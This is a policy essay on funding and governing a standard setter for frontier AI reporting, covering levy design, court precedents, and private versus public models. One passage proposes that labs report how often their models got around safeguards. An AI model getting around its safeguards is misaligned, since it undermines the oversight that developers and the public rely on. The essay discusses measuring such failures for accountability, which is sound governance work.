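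The companies that pay FASB's fee would fund the standard setter, along with unlisted frontier developers, which would be valued at the price in their latest share sale. No payer would owe more than 5% of the total, and the others would cover any excess. The law would set the levy at $60 million for each of the first five years. The standard setter would spend $50 million a year and save $10 million, so after five years it would have a reserve equal to one year's spending. The Treasury could advance money for the first year, as Section 109 allowed it to do for the PCAOB.

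From the sixth year, the trustees would propose a budget every three years, and the agency would set the levy between $45 million and $60 million a year, adjusted for inflation. If the agency missed a 45-day deadline for setting the levy, the previous levy would continue. The agency could withdraw the body's recognition only after taking public comment and finding in writing that the body had failed a legal criterion. The withdrawal would take effect 18 months later.

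### How the design copes with pressure

If the largest lab threatened to leave, it would still have to pay the levy, and refusing would withhold at most 5% of the total. It would also still have to follow the reporting rules, as long as the law applies them to any frontier model sold in the United States. A more serious threat is that its experts would stop helping the board.

Thomas suggests a standing committee of the labs' safety officers with direct access to the board of his organization. The committee would make it harder for one lab to keep all its knowledge to itself, but its members would still work for the labs. The standard setter would also need its own specialists and regular contact with government testers and independent evaluators. Even then, it would know less about an unreleased model than the lab that built the model.

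A hostile administration is harder to resist. The PCAOB is funded by a levy, but the SEC still pressed it to cut pay and spending in 2025. Under this design, an agency could not cut the levy below $45 million, and the levy would stay the same if the agency delayed its decision. But the PCAOB would send the invoices, and the SEC controls the PCAOB. The law should therefore make payment due on a fixed date even without an invoice and let the standard setter collect the money itself.

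If the agency has the final say, no budget rule can stop the administration from rejecting every standard the board issues. But the administration would have to reject them openly, and the texts would remain available. New York's new AI office could adopt one under its own rulemaking power, and a foreign government could also adopt one. If the agency withdrew recognition, the 18-month delay and the reserve would give the board about two and a half years to find another sponsor. The delay and the reserve would not save the board if Congress repealed the levy and no one else wanted its standards.

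Finally, suppose the board requires every lab to report how often its model got around its safeguards, and all the labs object. Even if they and the technology companies behind them owe a fifth of the levy, they can't withhold their share. The two board members from labs can't block the rule on their own, so the labs would have to persuade two of the other five or take their case to the agency, the White House or Congress.

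Opponents of a rule that labs report every failure might also be right. Such reports could reveal a weakness before anyone had fixed it, or make labs that test more thoroughly look worse. A lab that tried 10,000 attacks and found 100 failures would report more failures than one that tried 100 and found five, although its failure rate was one-fifth as high. The board should first try the rule on old reports, and should require labs to report the number and difficulty of their attempts as well as the number of failures. If Congress still passed a law against the rule, the board's design would have failed to protect it, but voters would know who had stopped it. It was much less clear who was responsible when FASB retreated on stock options in 1994.

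### Would the levy survive in court?

The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the FCC uses those estimates to set the charge. The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power to raise money and that the FCC had given the private company too much say over the charge.

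The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. Congress had said what the money was for and required a "sufficient" amount, which rules out charging too much as well as too little. The Court did not require Congress to set a maximum in dollars. It also found that the private company only advised the FCC, which made the final decision.

A levy for an AI reporting standard setter would therefore be legally safest if Congress defined its purpose and a government agency set the amount. The design meets both conditions, and even when the levy renews automatically, it stays at an amount that Congress or the agency has already chosen. Copying FASB's fee would be riskier because private trustees set FASB's budget and the SEC only reviews the charge. FASB's arrangement has lasted more than 20 years, but a court might still reject a new version.

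The standards also raise a legal problem, because courts have limited how far Congress can let private bodies make binding rules (the private nondelegation doctrine). Thomas concludes that a private body's rules can't take effect without government approval, and notes that some courts have also expected the agency to be able to edit them. The design lets the agency reject or replace a standard, but not edit it. This might satisfy the courts, because the agency keeps the final decision, but the labs would probably challenge the design.

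Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, makes a broader objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026). He argues that FINRA violates the Constitution because it examines firms, enforces federal law and writes regulations without properly appointed officers. His foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. A reporting standard setter would neither examine firms nor enforce the law, so much of the objection would not apply to it. If courts accepted the part about writing regulations, the agency would have to adopt each standard as its own rule.

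A lab might also argue that the levy forces it to pay for speech it opposes. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory charge on mushroom producers, which was used mainly for advertising. The standard setter would have a much better defense if it spent the levy on writing standards and not on campaigns about AI policy.

The levy would probably survive a legal challenge if the agency had the final say over both the amount and the standards. But a hostile administration would use that same power against the standard setter, so this legal protection would somewhat reduce the standard setter's independence.

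### The case for a public agency

A public agency would be simpler and would avoid the doubts about private bodies. Congress could let it write the reporting rules and fund it through taxes or a levy. Voters could hold elected officials responsible for its decisions, and its staff could see classified information. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the federal government to hold every developer's safety framework to minimum standards. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* would have private testers check models against standards set by Congress or through public rulemaking.

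Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency that can block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Thomas acknowledges that Congress could in theory give an agency the advantages he wants from a private body, including industry funding and high pay, but says it has never done so. His point is stronger for a body that must hire many $1 million engineers than for one that writes reporting rules.

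Political control is the better reason to hesitate. In June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* removed an important protection for agency leaders against being fired by the president. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them entirely. Wilf-Townsend reports that, according to Anthropic, the order did not explain the security concern in detail. An administration that wanted to favor one lab could write reporting rules that made that lab's rivals look worse.

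A private board would not remove this danger, because the agency would still accept or reject its work. But the board would publish a draft written by people the president can't dismiss, which would make favoritism easier to see. This advantage is modest and applies mainly to reporting. Blocking releases and examining secret capabilities are jobs for a public agency. If Congress won't pass a broad levy, reporting rules from a taxpayer-funded agency would be better than rules from a private body funded by the labs.

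### The case for starting now with the labs' money

Supporters of an industry-funded body can point out that passing a law may take years, while models improve every few months. The labs already have the money and expertise. FASB and the IASB both began with voluntary contributions, and their standards became useful long before anyone settled their funding. A body that started in early 2027 could at least get the labs to count failed safeguards in the same way.

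In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organizations could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. Starting with one is risky because temporary arrangements tend to last. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs, with protection from antitrust law. He adds that early participants would set norms that would likely persist after formal recognition. He offers this as a reason for labs to join, but it is also a reason not to let them choose the norms alone. Donors can also be hard to replace. The IASB is still looking for stable funding after 25 years.

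The labs could reduce the danger by giving up control of their money at the start. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting multiyear funding and access to models in the same agreement, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either. For a standard setter costing $50 million a year, the five labs could pay $150 million upfront into an independent account to cover the first three years, with the largest lab contributing $45 million. Nobody could then cut the budget over a rule in the second year, but the labs could again threaten to withhold funding as renewal approached.

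The charter should therefore end industry funding after the third year. If Congress had not created a levy by then, the body would have to find a funder outside the industry or close, leaving its standards free for any government to use. The outside trustees and limits on shareholdings should apply from the first day, and the labs should have no vote on the standards.
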